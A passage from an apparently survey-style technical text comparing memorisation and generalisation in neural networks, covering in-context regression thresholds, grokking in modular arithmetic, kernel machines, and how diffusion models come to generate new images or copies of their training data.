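Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, accepted the geometry but disputed the choice of space. A point on a circular arc between two others is between them in the ordinary sense, but it lies off the straight line that joins them and so outside their convex hull. Measured by distance along the arc, it would be inside. The activity of a network's units might be similar, varying with a few underlying quantities along a surface that curves through many dimensions.

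Bonnasse-Gahot trained classifiers on handwritten digits and small photographs. A second network, an autoencoder, compressed the 128 numbers in each classifier's last layer before the decision into 2, 4, 8 or 16 numbers, then reconstructed them. Four or eight numbers were enough to keep the original accuracy, and more accurate classifiers needed fewer. Nearly all the test images fell inside the hull of the training images with four or eight numbers, but about half did with sixteen.

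The two sides are compatible because a non-linear change of coordinates can move a point from outside a hull to inside it. In a space with only a few dimensions, tens of thousands of training points will enclose almost any new point, as Bárány and Füredi's threshold would suggest. Bonnasse-Gahot's more informative finding is that so few dimensions preserve the networks' accuracy. This may be partly because the networks only had to sort images into ten classes, and ten class centres always fit in a flat space of nine dimensions. A language model has to distinguish tens of thousands of possible next tokens, so there is little reason to assume its representations are as simple.

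The dispute is also about inputs, whereas Chiang's remark was about outputs. An input outside the hull can receive an ordinary output, as when a classifier correctly labels an unusual photograph of a dog. Whether an input lies inside or outside the hull is therefore no evidence of whether the network is averaging or producing something original.

Bonnasse-Gahot also found that in the sixteen-dimensional space, where the test images split about evenly between the inside and outside of the hull, distance to the nearest training example predicted whether the classifier would be right much better than hull membership did. The classifier was more often wrong on images far from any training example, even inside the hull. Bonnasse-Gahot regards this as typical of interpolation, and a predictor based on similarity to stored examples would produce the same pattern. The finding isn't decisive, because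 unusual inputs tend to be harder for other reasons. A badly written 7 is far from most other 7s and is also difficult to read, so errors would cluster on such images even if the network had learned very well what a 7 is.

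## Experiments where the true distribution is known

Nobody knows the true probability of the next word in an English sentence, so nobody can check directly whether a language model has learned it. But researchers who generate the data with their own program can calculate both the memorising predictor, which is best if only the cases seen in training can occur, and the generalising predictor, which is best if new cases from the population can occur too. The two often give different answers to the same input, so comparing a trained network's outputs with both shows how the network behaves when the training data don't determine the answer.

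### Labels with a known error rate

In a simple version, researchers add errors to the labels of real photographs at a known rate. Nakkiran and Bansal (2020), in *Distributional Generalization*, labelled 50,000 small photographs from CIFAR-10, a standard collection with ten classes, as "animal" or "object". They changed each cat's label to "object" with 30% probability. They trained an image classifier until it reproduced every training label, including the wrong ones, and tested it on new photographs.

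Only 3% of all the labels were wrong, and the labels did not identify which animals were cats. The network still classified roughly 30% of the new cats as objects, while its results for other animals hardly changed. It might instead have ignored the errors or spread its mistakes over all the animals.

An average of the labels can't explain this. If "animal" counts as 1 and "object" as 0, the conditional mean for a cat is 0.7, which rounds to "animal" for every cat. The mode is also "animal". Nakkiran and Bansal concluded that the classifier behaves like a sampler from p(y|x). Against labels with the same error rate, a sampler is right about 58% of cats, compared with 70% for always answering "animal". Two independent samplers would also agree with each other on 58% of cats. Nakkiran and Bansal conjectured that agreement matches accuracy in general, so two classifiers of the same type, trained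 separately to fit their labels exactly, should agree about as often as each is right. They called the wider pattern distributional generalisation, meaning that a classifier's outputs on new inputs have nearly the same distribution as its outputs on the training set.

The trained network is a "sampler" only across many photographs, because it is a fixed function and always gives the same photograph the same label. The 30% is the share of cats it mislabels. Nearest-neighbour prediction, which copies the label of the most similar training photograph, would produce the same share, because if a new cat's nearest neighbour is another cat, that neighbour's label is wrong with probability 30%. Nakkiran and Bansal proved their conjectures for this method and found the same behaviour in kernel machines and decision trees. So the classifier's outputs fit the conditional description, but the mechanism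 behind them could still be a kind of copying.

### Regression from examples in a prompt

To separate the two descriptions, we need a problem where the stored cases and the population's rule lead to clearly different answers. Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) used linear regression in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*. Each prompt contains up to 16 examples, each with an input x (eight numbers) and an output y (one number). All examples in a prompt follow the same rule, y = w · x plus noise, and the eight weights in w are the task. A transformer has to predict each y from its x and the examples before it.

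Before training, Raventós and colleagues drew a fixed set of M tasks from a normal distribution centred on zero. Each training prompt used one of these tasks with new inputs and new noise, so no two prompts were the same even when they shared a task. They then tested the model on new tasks drawn from the same distribution.

Training minimised squared error, so the ideal output is the conditional mean of y. But the conditional mean depends on which tasks can occur. If only the M training tasks can, the best estimate of w is

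w_mem = Σᵢ pᵢ · wᵢ, with pᵢ proportional to exp(−Σⱼ (yⱼ − wᵢ · xⱼ)² / 2σ²),

where σ² is the variance of the noise, 0.25 in the main experiments. Each training task gets a weight according to how well it fits the examples so far, and the weights add up to one. This is an average of stored tasks in the strictest sense, so it can never leave their convex hull.

If any task from the bell curve can occur, the best estimate is ridge regression:

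w_ridge = (XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹ Xᵀy.

The rows of X are the example inputs, y lists their outputs, and I is the identity matrix. The formula is a least-squares fit shrunk slightly towards zero, which helps because the tasks cluster around zero. The M training tasks do not appear in it.

With one weight instead of eight, a task is the slope of a line, and both estimates are easy to work out by hand. Suppose the training slopes were 1 and 3, and the prompt comes from a new line with slope 5, starting with the example x = 1, y = 5. Slope 1 misses this point by 4 and slope 3 misses it by 2, so their weights are in the ratio e^(−16/0.5) to e^(−4/0.5), or e^(−32) to e^(−8). Slope 3 gets practically all the weight, and the memorising estimate is 3. Ridge gives 5/(1 + 0.25) = 4. After three identical examples, ridge gives 15/3.25, or about 4.6, while the memorising estimate is still 3.

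| Slope behind the prompt | Examples, all at x = 1 | Memorising estimate | Ridge estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (in training) | one | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| 3 (in training) | one | 3.00 | 2.40 |
| 2.5 (new) | one | 2.96 | 2.00 |
| 2.5 (new) | three | 3.00 | 2.31 |
| 5 (new) | one | 3.00 | 4.00 |
| 5 (new) | three | 3.00 | 4.62 |

The memorising predictor is better on the training slopes, so it has the lower training loss. A slope of 2.5 lies between the two training slopes, so some weighted average of them would be exactly right, but the predictor's estimate moves to 3 and stays there. Although the formula is an average, it works more like a lookup in practice, because a few examples are enough to rule out every stored task except the closest.

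With up to about 64 training tasks, the transformer's error closely followed that of the memorising predictor. It was as low as possible on the training tasks and much higher than ridge's on new ones. With more tasks, the transformer departed from the memorising predictor and approached ridge, with far fewer tasks than the memorising predictor needed to do the same.

Raventós and colleagues then gave the network more prompts for each task. With 2¹⁰ to 2¹⁴ tasks, this moved its predictions away from ridge, as one would expect if it were learning its training tasks more thoroughly. Above a threshold between 2¹⁴ (16,384) and 2¹⁵ (32,768) tasks, the effect reversed, and more prompts moved its predictions closer to ridge on both training tasks and new ones. Too little exposure to each task doesn't explain the reversal, because a run of 500,000 steps with 256 prompts per step contains about 3,900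 prompts for each of 2¹⁵ tasks.

So the transformer came close to the conditional mean of the population instead of learning the conditional mean of its training distribution. Its training loss was therefore higher than it could have been.

Raventós and colleagues also tested whether the network had simply stored the tasks imprecisely. They blurred each task in the memorising formula into a small bell curve, using the width that gave the best results on new tasks, and the transformer still did better. They also trained a smaller transformer for four times as long, and its threshold stayed between 2¹¹ and 2¹² tasks.

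Weight decay, which shrinks a network's parameters slightly at every training step, lowered the threshold consistently as its strength increased, but it also made the predictions worse overall. Adding layers or widening the embeddings (the vectors that represent each token) raised the threshold for the small transformer, presumably because a larger network can store more tasks.

The threshold number of tasks roughly doubled each time the number of dimensions doubled, from about 2¹⁴ with 8 dimensions to 2¹⁵ with 16 and 2¹⁶ with 32. The number of stored examples needed to cover the space of possible tasks would grow exponentially with the number of dimensions. Lu, Letey and colleagues (2025), in *Asymptotic theory of in-context learning by linear attention*, derived a similar transition mathematically for a simplified transformer, in a limit where the number of tasks grows in proportion to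 the dimension. *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* (2026) finds that the test loss rises during training with 10 training tasks and falls steadily with 100.

The test tasks that Raventós and colleagues call "fundamentally new" came from the same bell curve as the training tasks. They were outside the support of the training distribution but inside that of the population. *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* (2025) reports a harder test, in which the training tasks covered only a limited range of directions. Even after training on many tasks from a narrow range, a model could do well on new tasks within that range but badly on tasks pointing the other way. Once the range extended to about 120°, transformers did well on tasks 175° from its centre, whatever their depth. A network can therefore generalise some way beyond the range it trained on, but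 training on many similar tasks does not make up for a narrow range.

### Loss against complexity

The memorising predictor has the lower training loss, so something else must favour ridge. Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025) argued in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* that it is simplicity. A predictor that memorises 2¹⁵ tasks with eight weights each has to store 262,144 numbers, whereas the ridge formula is the same length for any number of tasks.

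Wurgaft and colleagues turned this into a quantitative model. It treats a network's output as a mixture of the two predictors, with weight s on the memorising one and 1 − s on the generalising one, where

s = 1/(1 + e^(−η)) and η = γ · N^(1−α) · ΔL − ΔC.

N is the number of training steps. ΔL is how much lower the memorising predictor's loss is on the training tasks, and ΔC is a penalty for its extra complexity. The constants α and γ, and an exponent in ΔC, come from fitting the model to real networks.

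Early in training N is small, so the complexity penalty dominates and the generalising predictor gets most of the weight. The first term grows with N; if α were 0.5, four times as many steps would double it. Given enough steps, it can exceed the penalty and shift the weight back to the memorising predictor. With a medium number of tasks, transformers first behaved like the generalising predictor and later like the memorising one in regression, classification, and a task about drawing coloured balls from urns. A model that stops improving on new tasks, and then gets worse, may still be improving on its training tasks.

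The formula also predicts that the time before memorisation returns grows faster than the number of tasks. Adding tasks makes the memorising predictor more complex and also reduces its advantage, because with many stored tasks the two predictors give nearly the same answers. Wurgaft and colleagues observed this faster-than-linear growth. They also found that wider networks memorised more, which corresponds to a smaller complexity penalty in the model.

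The model fits very well for one with only three fitted constants. In regression, it explained an average of 97% of the variance in the transformers' predictions across many settings. Its weak point is the measure of complexity. Wurgaft and colleagues estimated complexity by compressing each predictor's code and data with ordinary compression software, but a predictor that compresses to a small file may not be easy for a transformer to represent. They acknowledge this, and also that they chose tasks where two predictors account for nearly all of the transformers' behaviour.

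Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, reached a similar explanation using a different measure of complexity. They trained two-layer transformers on nearly the same regression task, and networks trained on intermediate numbers of tasks again approached ridge regression before turning towards the memorising predictor. They measured the complexity of the trained network itself, which doesn't require a compressor, and found support for the same trade-off. However, their measure can't be calculated for an ideal predictor in advance.

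*In-Context Learning Before Specialisation* (Cagnetta and Christensen, October 2026) presents a theory with no fitted constants. Each document's words are drawn at random from one of D topics, where a topic is a list of K word probabilities. This is equivalent to the urn task. The generalising predictor counts the words so far and adds one to each count, so a word that has appeared 3 times in 8, from a vocabulary of 32, gets a probability of (3 + 1)/(8 + 32) = 0.1. The memorising predictor infers which known topic the document came from and uses that topic's stored probabilities.

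The counting rule belongs to a family with K² parameters, where K is the vocabulary size, so the amount of data needed to learn it doesn't depend on the number of topics, D. Learning the topics takes more training words, because it means estimating about D × K probabilities. In one experiment, with 32 words and 512 topics, that is about 16,000 probabilities, compared with about 1,000 parameters for the counting rule's family. As the number of training documents grew, a one-layer transformer first improved on both the training topics and new ones. With still more documents, its loss on the training topics kept falling to the theoretical minimum, while its loss on new topics rose.

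The test documents for the old topics were new, so this is not overfitting in the usual sense. Cagnetta and Christensen point out that the memorising predictor is the true conditional distribution for text generated from the training topics. Someone who wants a model of those 512 topics should therefore prefer it, and it counts as a failure only if other topics can appear later.

Researchers disagree about whether memorisation always returns with enough training. Raventós and colleagues found that above their threshold, further training brought the network closer to ridge regression. Wurgaft and colleagues found that even with many tasks, their networks kept drifting slowly towards memorisation. Cagnetta and Christensen argue that a sufficiently expressive and well-trained model must eventually specialise, because the training data contain only the D topics. But a real network has limited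 capacity and might never be able to store them all.

### The circuits behind the two predictors

Looking inside the transformers helps somewhat with this disagreement. In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) trained two-layer transformers on a fixed set of ten-state Markov chains, random sequences in which the probabilities for the next state depend only on the current one. They traced a separate circuit for each way of predicting by disabling connections one at a time and measuring the effect on the predictions.

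The generalising circuit uses two attention layers, the parts of a transformer that move information between positions in the text. The first copies each state into the position after it. The second finds earlier positions where the copied state matches the current one, and averages the states there. If the current state is 4, and 7 followed six of the ten earlier 4s, the circuit gives 7 a probability of about 0.6. It works on chains that were not in training because it uses only information from the prompt.

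The memorising circuit also averages, but it does so to identify which chain generated the prompt. It turns each pair of neighbouring states into a vector and averages these vectors over the whole prompt. A later layer uses the result to look up the chain's stored probabilities. Gibson and colleagues tested this by taking the averaged vector from a sequence generated by one chain and inserting it while the network processed a sequence from another. The network then predicted according to the first chain.

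Both circuits average vectors inside the network, so averaging alone doesn't explain why they behave differently on new data. One averages what happened in the prompt and can handle a new chain, while the other averages clues to a chain's identity and can only return what the network has stored.

Gibson and colleagues found two thresholds with different causes. The lower one, at about 94 chains, depends on how quickly the network learns to generalise relative to how quickly it memorises. Below it, the network starts memorising before the generalising circuit has formed. Slowing the learning of that circuit roughly doubled the threshold, and making memorisation easier by telling the network which chain it was dealing with raised the threshold tenfold. Between this threshold and the upper one, the network generalises first and memorises later.

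The upper threshold, at about 7,000 chains, seems to come from the network's limited capacity. Beyond it, the network can't reliably store and retrieve the chains, so the generalising circuit should last indefinitely. No run can go on forever, so this figure is extrapolated from how the delay before memorisation grows as chains are added. Extrapolating from the share of chains memorised gave about 5,000. If the capacity explanation is right, it accounts for much of the disagreement, since whether memorisation returns would depend on the number of tasks relative to the particular network's capacity. Gibson and colleagues note a similar pattern of early generalisation and later memorisation in image generators.

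### Modular addition

In modular arithmetic, networks often memorise the training data before they generalise, whereas in regression memorisation tends to come second. Addition modulo 97 works like addition on a clock face with 97 hours, so 60 + 50 gives 13. The full table has 97 × 97 = 9,409 entries, and a network can be trained on some of them and tested on the rest. *Grokking* (Power, Burda and colleagues, 2022) represented each number by an arbitrary symbol, so the input didn't indicate that 13 comes after 12, or even that the symbols were numbers.

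In their best-known run, Power and colleagues trained a small transformer on half of the table for division modulo 97. It got nearly every training entry right in under 1,000 steps, but showed very little sign of generalising until about 100,000. Its accuracy on the held-out entries then climbed, and was close to perfect after nearly a million steps. They named this delayed generalisation "grokking". Anyone who stopped the run at 10,000 steps would reasonably have concluded that the network had only memorised the training entries.

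The delay is most pronounced when the training set is barely large enough for the network to generalise. With more data, the two accuracies rise together. *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026) used only 20% of the addition table, 1,882 entries, because larger shares remove the delay. The network also can't find a rule for every table. For x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, Power and colleagues' transformers fitted the training entries but never generalised within the training time allowed, even with 95% of the entries.

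Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out how small transformers do modular addition once they have generalised. The networks represent numbers as angles, so that adding becomes turning around a circle. To choose an answer c for a + b modulo p, one can use terms of the form

cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p),

where k is a whole number that sets how many times the numbers wrap around the circle. If p is prime and k is not a multiple of it, this reaches its maximum of 1 only when c is the right answer. The same procedure works for every pair, including the ones left out of training. Nanda and colleagues found that this mechanism grew gradually while the network was still relying on memorised entries, and that training later removed the memorised part. The sudden jump in test accuracy was the visible end of a slower change.

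The loss-and-complexity account can explain why the order differs from regression. In modular addition, the rule fits the training entries as well as a lookup table does, so memorising has no lasting advantage in loss and a simpler solution can replace it. In regression with a fixed set of tasks, the memorising predictor has a lower loss. In Power and colleagues' experiments, weight decay more than halved the data needed compared with most other changes to training. But their million-step run used no weight decay, so an explicit penalty on large parameters can't be the only source of the preference for simple solutions.

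Kernel machines are an especially useful comparison because they compute a weighted sum over stored examples. When the inputs are arbitrary symbols, similarity is a poor guide to modular addition. The training pairs most similar to (60, 50) are those that share one of its numbers, such as (60, 51) or (59, 50). None of them has the right answer, because changing one number always changes the sum, so a method that copies its nearest neighbours would do worse than guessing at random.

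Mallinar, Beaglehole and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence in non-neural models*, let the kernel change. Their procedure fits a kernel machine exactly to the training entries, measures which combinations of input features the output depends on most, transforms the inputs to emphasise those combinations, and starts again. It involves no neural network and no gradient descent. On arithmetic modulo 61, the test accuracy was near zero for the first several rounds, then rose sharply to 100%. The training loss was zero in every round, so it gave no hint of the change. (Grokking occurs in other simple models as well. Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023), in *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, found it in linear regression and in Gaussian processes, a statistical method based on kernels.)

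The measure of similarity did change. The learned features gradually took on a striped pattern, in which the entry for a pair of numbers depends only on their difference (or, in a variant, on their sum). Mallinar and colleagues found the same pattern in neural networks trained on the same tasks. When they built random features with this pattern and gave them to an ordinary kernel machine, it generalised without learning any features, and did better than the one that had learned its own. They also proved that a kernel machine with suitable features of this type, trained on the whole subtraction table, carries out the same kind of calculation on a circle that earlier work had found in neural networks.

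A weighted sum over training examples can therefore fill in a table by calculation if it compares the examples in the right way. So Domingos's theorem does not by itself limit networks to retrieving and blending what they have stored.

### From toy tasks to language

None of these thresholds can be applied as a number to a large language model. They are measured in tasks, and as Raventós and colleagues say, it isn't clear how to divide a large collection of text into tasks or measure how diverse they are. A page of a cookery forum might count as one task or a dozen. There is also no agreed population from which to define the generalising predictor for text, and the clean comparison in these experiments depended on having such a population.

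The effects of model size are also hard to predict. In the toy experiments, more capacity favoured memorisation, and more varied data favoured generalisation. Larger language models usually have more of both, so the experiments don't settle which effect would be stronger. They do suggest that the answer could differ between skills within one model. When Mallinar and colleagues trained their kernel method on two arithmetic tasks at once, it began to generalise on them at different times. A language model might similarly calculate some kinds of answer while still reciting others, and we couldn't tell which from its average loss.

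Where the toy networks generalised, a fairly simple rule had generated all the data, and they succeeded by recovering that rule or a good approximation to it. A model of human text may have no such rule to recover. Accurate predictions on a new regression task or a missing table entry show that a network can go beyond its training examples, but they are not evidence that it can go beyond the process that produced those examples. A model trained on human mathematics would need to go beyond that process to prove an open conjecture.

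## Experiments on image generators

Nobody can calculate the generalising predictor for an image generator, because nobody can write down the population distribution of photographs. But for diffusion models, the type of network behind many image generators, the memorising predictor has an exact formula, which is an average of the training images. If the averaging description is literally true of any modern network, it should be true of diffusion models.

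### From static to pictures

A diffusion model learns to remove noise. During training, a program takes an image x (a list of pixel values) and adds to each value an independent random number drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. The network receives the noisy image y and is trained to minimise the squared error between its output and x, at many noise levels from faint grain to pure static. The ideal output is therefore the conditional mean, the average of all the clean images that could have produced y, weighted by how likely each one is given y.

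Under heavy noise this average is a blur, because the static could hide almost any picture. For this reason, generation doesn't stop at the first guess. The program starts from pure static, moves the picture part of the way towards the network's guess, computes a new guess at a lower noise level, and continues until no noise is left. If D(y) is the guess and a step lowers the noise from σ to σ′, the new picture is

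y′ = D(y) + (σ′/σ) · (y − D(y)).

Halving the noise moves the picture halfway to the guess. In this version all the randomness comes from the starting static, so the same static always produces the same picture.

A diffusion model models a distribution by learning averages, so a series of averages can produce a realistic image. Kadkhodaie, Simoncelli and colleagues (2023) explain how this works in *Generalization in Diffusion Models Arises from Geometry-Adaptive Harmonic Representations*. The step from the noisy image to the conditional mean points in the direction in which the probability of noisy images rises fastest, so the conditional means at all noise levels together determine the whole distribution of clean images. Kadkhodaie and colleagues also prove that the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true and generated distributions is at most a weighted total of the network's excess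 squared error over all noise levels.

### Why the perfect denoiser copies

Suppose that only the N training images can occur. The conditional mean is then

D(y) = Σᵢ wᵢ(y) · xᵢ, with wᵢ(y) proportional to exp(−‖y − xᵢ‖² / 2σ²),

where ‖y − xᵢ‖ is the distance between the noisy picture and training image i. This is the memorising predictor from the regression experiments, with images in place of tasks. Kaiser and Kollmann (2026), in *Beyond Sample Copying*, work out what happens at the extremes. As the noise grows, the weights even out and the guess approaches the average of the whole training set. As the noise shrinks, all the weight moves to the nearest training image.

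The smallest interesting case has images of one pixel and a training set of two, −1 and +1. The weight on +1 divided by the weight on −1 is exp(2y/σ²), which gives

D(y) = tanh(y/σ²),

where tanh is an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to +1. For y = 0.2 and σ = 1, the best guess is about 0.2, not far from the midpoint. For the same y and σ = 0.2, it is 0.9999. With so little noise, 0.2 lies four standard deviations from +1 and six from −1, which makes +1 about 22,000 times as likely to be the source.

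Starting from y = 0.2 at σ = 1 and halving the noise at each step gives the following sequence.

| Noise level σ | Current value y | Best guess tanh(y/σ²) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.66 |
| 0.25 | 0.43 | 1.00 |
| 0.125 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| 0.0625 | 0.86 | 1.00 |

Removing the remaining noise leaves +1, a training image. A start at −0.2 would have led to −1 in the same way. Only a start at exactly 0, which has probability zero, would have stayed at 0, the average of the two images. *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models* (Kamb and Ganguli, 2025) describes the mechanism as positive feedback. The closer the picture comes to one training image, the more weight that image gets in the average, and the more strongly the next step moves the picture towards it. Averaging at every step therefore produces copies of training images rather than blurred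 outputs.

The training loss also constrains image generators more than it constrains next-token predictors. Noise can in principle turn any training image into any other image, so the denoising loss has a single best output for every possible input. In practice, the constraint is weak for inputs that adding noise to training images almost never produces, such as an image midway between two faces when there is little noise.

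*Provable Separations between Memorization and Generalization in Diffusion Models* (2025) proves that the population's denoiser does not minimise the training loss. For data in well-separated clusters, its loss at low noise stays substantially above the minimum unless the number of training examples is exponential in the number of dimensions. The paper also proves that a network has to grow with the training set to represent the memorising denoiser, whereas a compact network can represent the population's denoiser. The regression experiments showed the same conflict between loss and complexity.

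A classifier can fit all its training labels and still do well on new photographs. Marion and Wu (2026), in *Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization*, stress that a diffusion model can't do the equivalent, because one that fits its training data perfectly produces only copies. A diffusion model therefore produces new pictures only when it hasn't fully minimised its training loss, and a theory of generalisation needs to explain why those pictures still look like faces.

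### Two networks with no training images in common

Kadkhodaie and colleagues tested how much the choice of training images affects what a network generates. They removed the duplicates from a collection of celebrity portraits and drew pairs of training sets with no image in common, each containing between 1 and 100,000 images. They trained one network on each set and had both networks in a pair generate images from the same random noise.

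With up to 100 images per set, each network reproduced faces from its own training set, so the two outputs showed different people. With 1,000 images, each output resembled a training face but was distorted in places. With 100,000, the two networks generated nearly identical faces that didn't resemble any image in either training set. They also removed noise equally well from new photographs and training photographs.

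Comparing the outputs of networks trained on two separate sets of 100,000 faces is a much more demanding test than low loss on fresh data. The researchers replaced every training example and the output hardly changed, which counts against describing a network as a weighted sum over its training examples. The networks had learned something that both sets of faces had in common.

Agreement doesn't prove that either network was right, since both could share the same bias. Kadkhodaie and colleagues tested for such a bias using images for which they knew roughly what the best denoiser would do. At any input, their networks act as if they break the picture into wave-like patterns that follow its contours, then weaken the patterns that look like noise. For images with smooth regions and smooth edges, this method is near-optimal in theory, and the networks' error was close to the lowest possible.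 For images that vary in only a few ways, the best method is different, but the networks still used some of the wave-like patterns and left in noise that the best method would have removed. The inductive bias suits photographs well, but the networks also apply it to data that it doesn't suit.

In one sense, averages also explain the agreement. Wang, Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Random Matrix Theory Perspective on the Consistency of Diffusion Models*, repeated the experiment with two separate sets of 30,000 faces and two architectures, one of them a transformer. All four networks gave similar pictures from the same static. The best linear denoiser, whose output is a weighted sum of the input pixels plus a constant, gave similar pictures too. It depends on the training set only through the mean of each pixel and the covariances, which record how pairs of pixels vary together. These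 hardly differ between two random sets of 30,000 faces. When Wang and colleagues split the data so that the means or variances differed, the networks agreed much less.

Part of what the networks share is therefore a set of averages over the training data. But these are averages of statistics, and a distribution with a given mean and covariance can produce any number of different pictures. The averages also explain only part of the consistency between networks. Pictures closer to the linear prediction were more consistent, but the correlation was just 0.24, and the deep networks' faces contain structure that means and covariances can't capture.

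In the same analysis, a linear denoiser trained on too few images treats fine detail as noise and pulls its output towards the mean of the dataset. Wang and colleagues found the same tendency in deep networks. More data weakens it, so this kind of blandness comes from too little data rather than from learning from many people at once.

### Mosaics of training patches

Kamb and Ganguli offer a more literal account of where new images come from. They studied convolutional networks, which calculate each output pixel from a window of surrounding input pixels, using the same rule at every position. Such a network can't implement the perfect denoiser if its window is smaller than the picture, because the weights in the formula depend on the whole picture.

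They derived the best denoiser that respects these two limits. It uses the same kind of weighted average, but each pixel has its own weights, which depend on how well the patch around it matches patches from the training images. Those patches can come from any position because the rule is the same everywhere. During generation, each small region goes through the same positive feedback as before and settles on a training patch. Distant regions can settle on patches from different images, so the finished picture is a mosaic. Each of its pixels has the same value as the central pixel of the training patch that best matches its surroundings.

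The simplest example has two training images, one all black and one all white. The perfect denoiser can generate only those two. A denoiser with a window of three by three pixels can generate any black-and-white picture in which each pixel has the majority colour of the nine pixels centred on it. Black and white stripes satisfy this condition as long as they are at least two pixels wide. If the picture is 32 pixels wide and its edges wrap around, vertical stripes alone allow about 4.9 million different pictures. None of them contains a grey pixel, although grey is the average of the two training images.

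Kamb and Ganguli then gave their formula and a trained network the same starting static and compared the resulting pictures. They measured the match by r², the share of the variation in one picture that the other accounts for. For handwritten digits, items of clothing, small photographs and faces, the median r² was between 0.94 and 0.96 with the best-matching architecture for each dataset. The formula involves no training, but its window shrinks as generation proceeds, and they set the window's size at each stage to match the trained network.

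The theory also reproduced the networks' mistakes, such as trousers with three legs and tops with three sleeves. Late in generation the window is less than about five pixels across, so one part of the picture can develop into a leg even if there are already two elsewhere. This is a convincing explanation of why the wrong number of limbs or fingers was long a telltale sign of AI-generated pictures.

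Most larger image generators also contain attention layers, which let distant parts of a picture influence each other. For one such network, trained on small photographs, the median r² fell to about 0.77. The perfect denoiser, which gives the wrong picture, scored 0.48 on the same images, so much of r² seems to come from matching the rough distribution of light and dark. The patch theory's score is a little over halfway from that baseline to a perfect match. In many cases the network's picture looked like the predicted mosaic with a recognisable object carved out of it, and the theory doesn't explain how attention does this.

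### Patches, or a distribution independent of the sample?

Kamb and Ganguli argue that a new image consists of pieces of particular training images. Kadkhodaie and colleagues argue that a network with enough data learns a distribution that doesn't depend on which images it was trained on. These accounts seem to conflict on whether image generators merely recombine their data.

The two descriptions conflict less than they seem to. Two sets of 100,000 faces with no portrait in common still contain almost the same edges, shadows and patches of skin at a scale of five pixels, so a mosaic made from one set would look much like a mosaic made from the other. At the start of generation the windows are large, and no large patch appears in both sets. But the noise is also heavy then, so the average covers a great many images and should be nearly the same for both sets. The patch formula may therefore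 give nearly the same result for either set, even though every term in it refers to a training image.

The accounts are harder to reconcile at intermediate scales, such as a whole eye or mouth. If the theory holds at that scale, a generated face could have one person's mouth and another's eyes, and a network trained on different people would have to use different eyes and mouths. A direct test would be to calculate the patch formula from one set of faces and measure how well it predicts the pictures generated by a network trained on the other set.

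Researchers also disagree about where the locality comes from. *Towards a Mechanistic Explanation of Diffusion Model Generalization* (2025) independently found a local bias shared by a range of pre-trained diffusion models, which suggests that the bias isn't limited to small convolutional networks. In *Locality in Image Diffusion Models Emerges from Data Statistics*, Lukoianov, Yuan and colleagues (2025) argue that locality comes mainly from the data rather than the architecture. Nearby pixels in photographs are strongly correlated, so the best guess for a pixel depends mostly on its neighbours. The best linear denoiser has no built-in preference for nearby pixels, yet it shows similar locality. On specialised datasets, the pattern of influence is very different. Lukoianov and colleagues used pixel correlations to build a formula that matched a deep network's denoising better than earlier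 hand-designed formulas.

If the training data alone determined how a network behaves, networks trained on the same images should behave alike. In *Diffusion Models, Denoiser Architecture and Creativity*, Levine and Weiss (2026) trained variants of the U-Net architecture on the same 1,000 faces and started them all from the same random noise. The variants differed in, among other things, the number of pooling layers, which shrink the picture inside the network and so widen the area that each output pixel depends on.

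| Network | Pictures it generated |
|---|---|
| Four pooling layers | Mostly copies of training images |
| Three pooling layers (standard) | New and fairly realistic faces |
| Two pooling layers | Highly distorted faces |
| Standard, with fewer channels | Blurred faces |
| Standard, with edges that wrap around | Pictures that ignore position in the frame |

The last two variants have the same window as the standard network, so window size can't be the whole explanation either. Levine and Weiss conclude that a diffusion model succeeds only if the bias of its architecture matches the distribution it has to learn. They prove this for simpler designs, such as a linear denoiser, which always generates a bell-shaped distribution with the mean and covariance of the training data. It therefore generates the same distribution for a dataset with two clusters as for one with three if those statistics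 are equal. The experiment used only 1,000 images, so it shows how much architecture matters when data are scarce. The agreement between architectures in Wang and colleagues' experiment suggests that the differences between reasonable architectures might be much smaller with 100,000 images.

Generating new images is therefore not much of an achievement in itself. Most of these networks did it, and several of the results were bad. Marion and Wu distinguish novelty, the absence of copies, from fidelity, the match to the true distribution. Neither is enough alone, since random static is perfectly novel and copies of the training images have excellent fidelity.

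### New images first, copies later

Whereas Kadkhodaie and colleagues compared networks at the end of training, Favero, Sclocchi and Wyart (2025), in *Bigger Isn't Always Memorizing*, tracked networks throughout training. They trained diffusion models with about half a billion parameters on sets of 2,048 to 16,384 small photographs. They counted a generated image as a copy if its distance to the nearest training image was less than a third of its distance to the second nearest.

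At first the loss fell on both training and held-out photographs, and the models produced new images. Then the two losses separated and copies began to appear. By the end of training, copies made up 1% of the output with the largest training set and all of it with the smaller ones. The model trained on 16,384 photographs produced its best images at about the point where the losses separated, and none of those images were copies. It had far more parameters than it needed to memorise its training set, so limited capacity can't explain why it hadn't produced copies by then.

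Favero and colleagues also repeated the experiment with separate training sets of 2,048 faces each. Early in training, the two models generated nearly identical faces from the same static. Later their outputs diverged, each moving towards its own training set. Two networks can therefore generate nearly the same images without 100,000 training images, but a small training set shortens the period during which they do.

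The number of training steps before copying begins is roughly proportional to the number of training images. Favero and colleagues explain this with a kernel model. In it, the time needed to learn the population's denoiser doesn't depend on the size of the training set, but the time needed to learn the sharp pull towards each individual image grows at least in proportion to that size. Marion and Wu confirmed this relationship and found that doubling the batch size, the number of images per step, halves the number of steps before copying begins. When copying begins therefore seems to depend on the number of passes through the data. If training uses each image only a few times, it should end long before copying begins, unless some images appear in the data many times.

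Transformers trained on a moderate number of regression tasks also generalised before they memorised. With enough tasks, they may never have switched to memorising, whereas the rule for diffusion models implies that more training data only delays memorisation.

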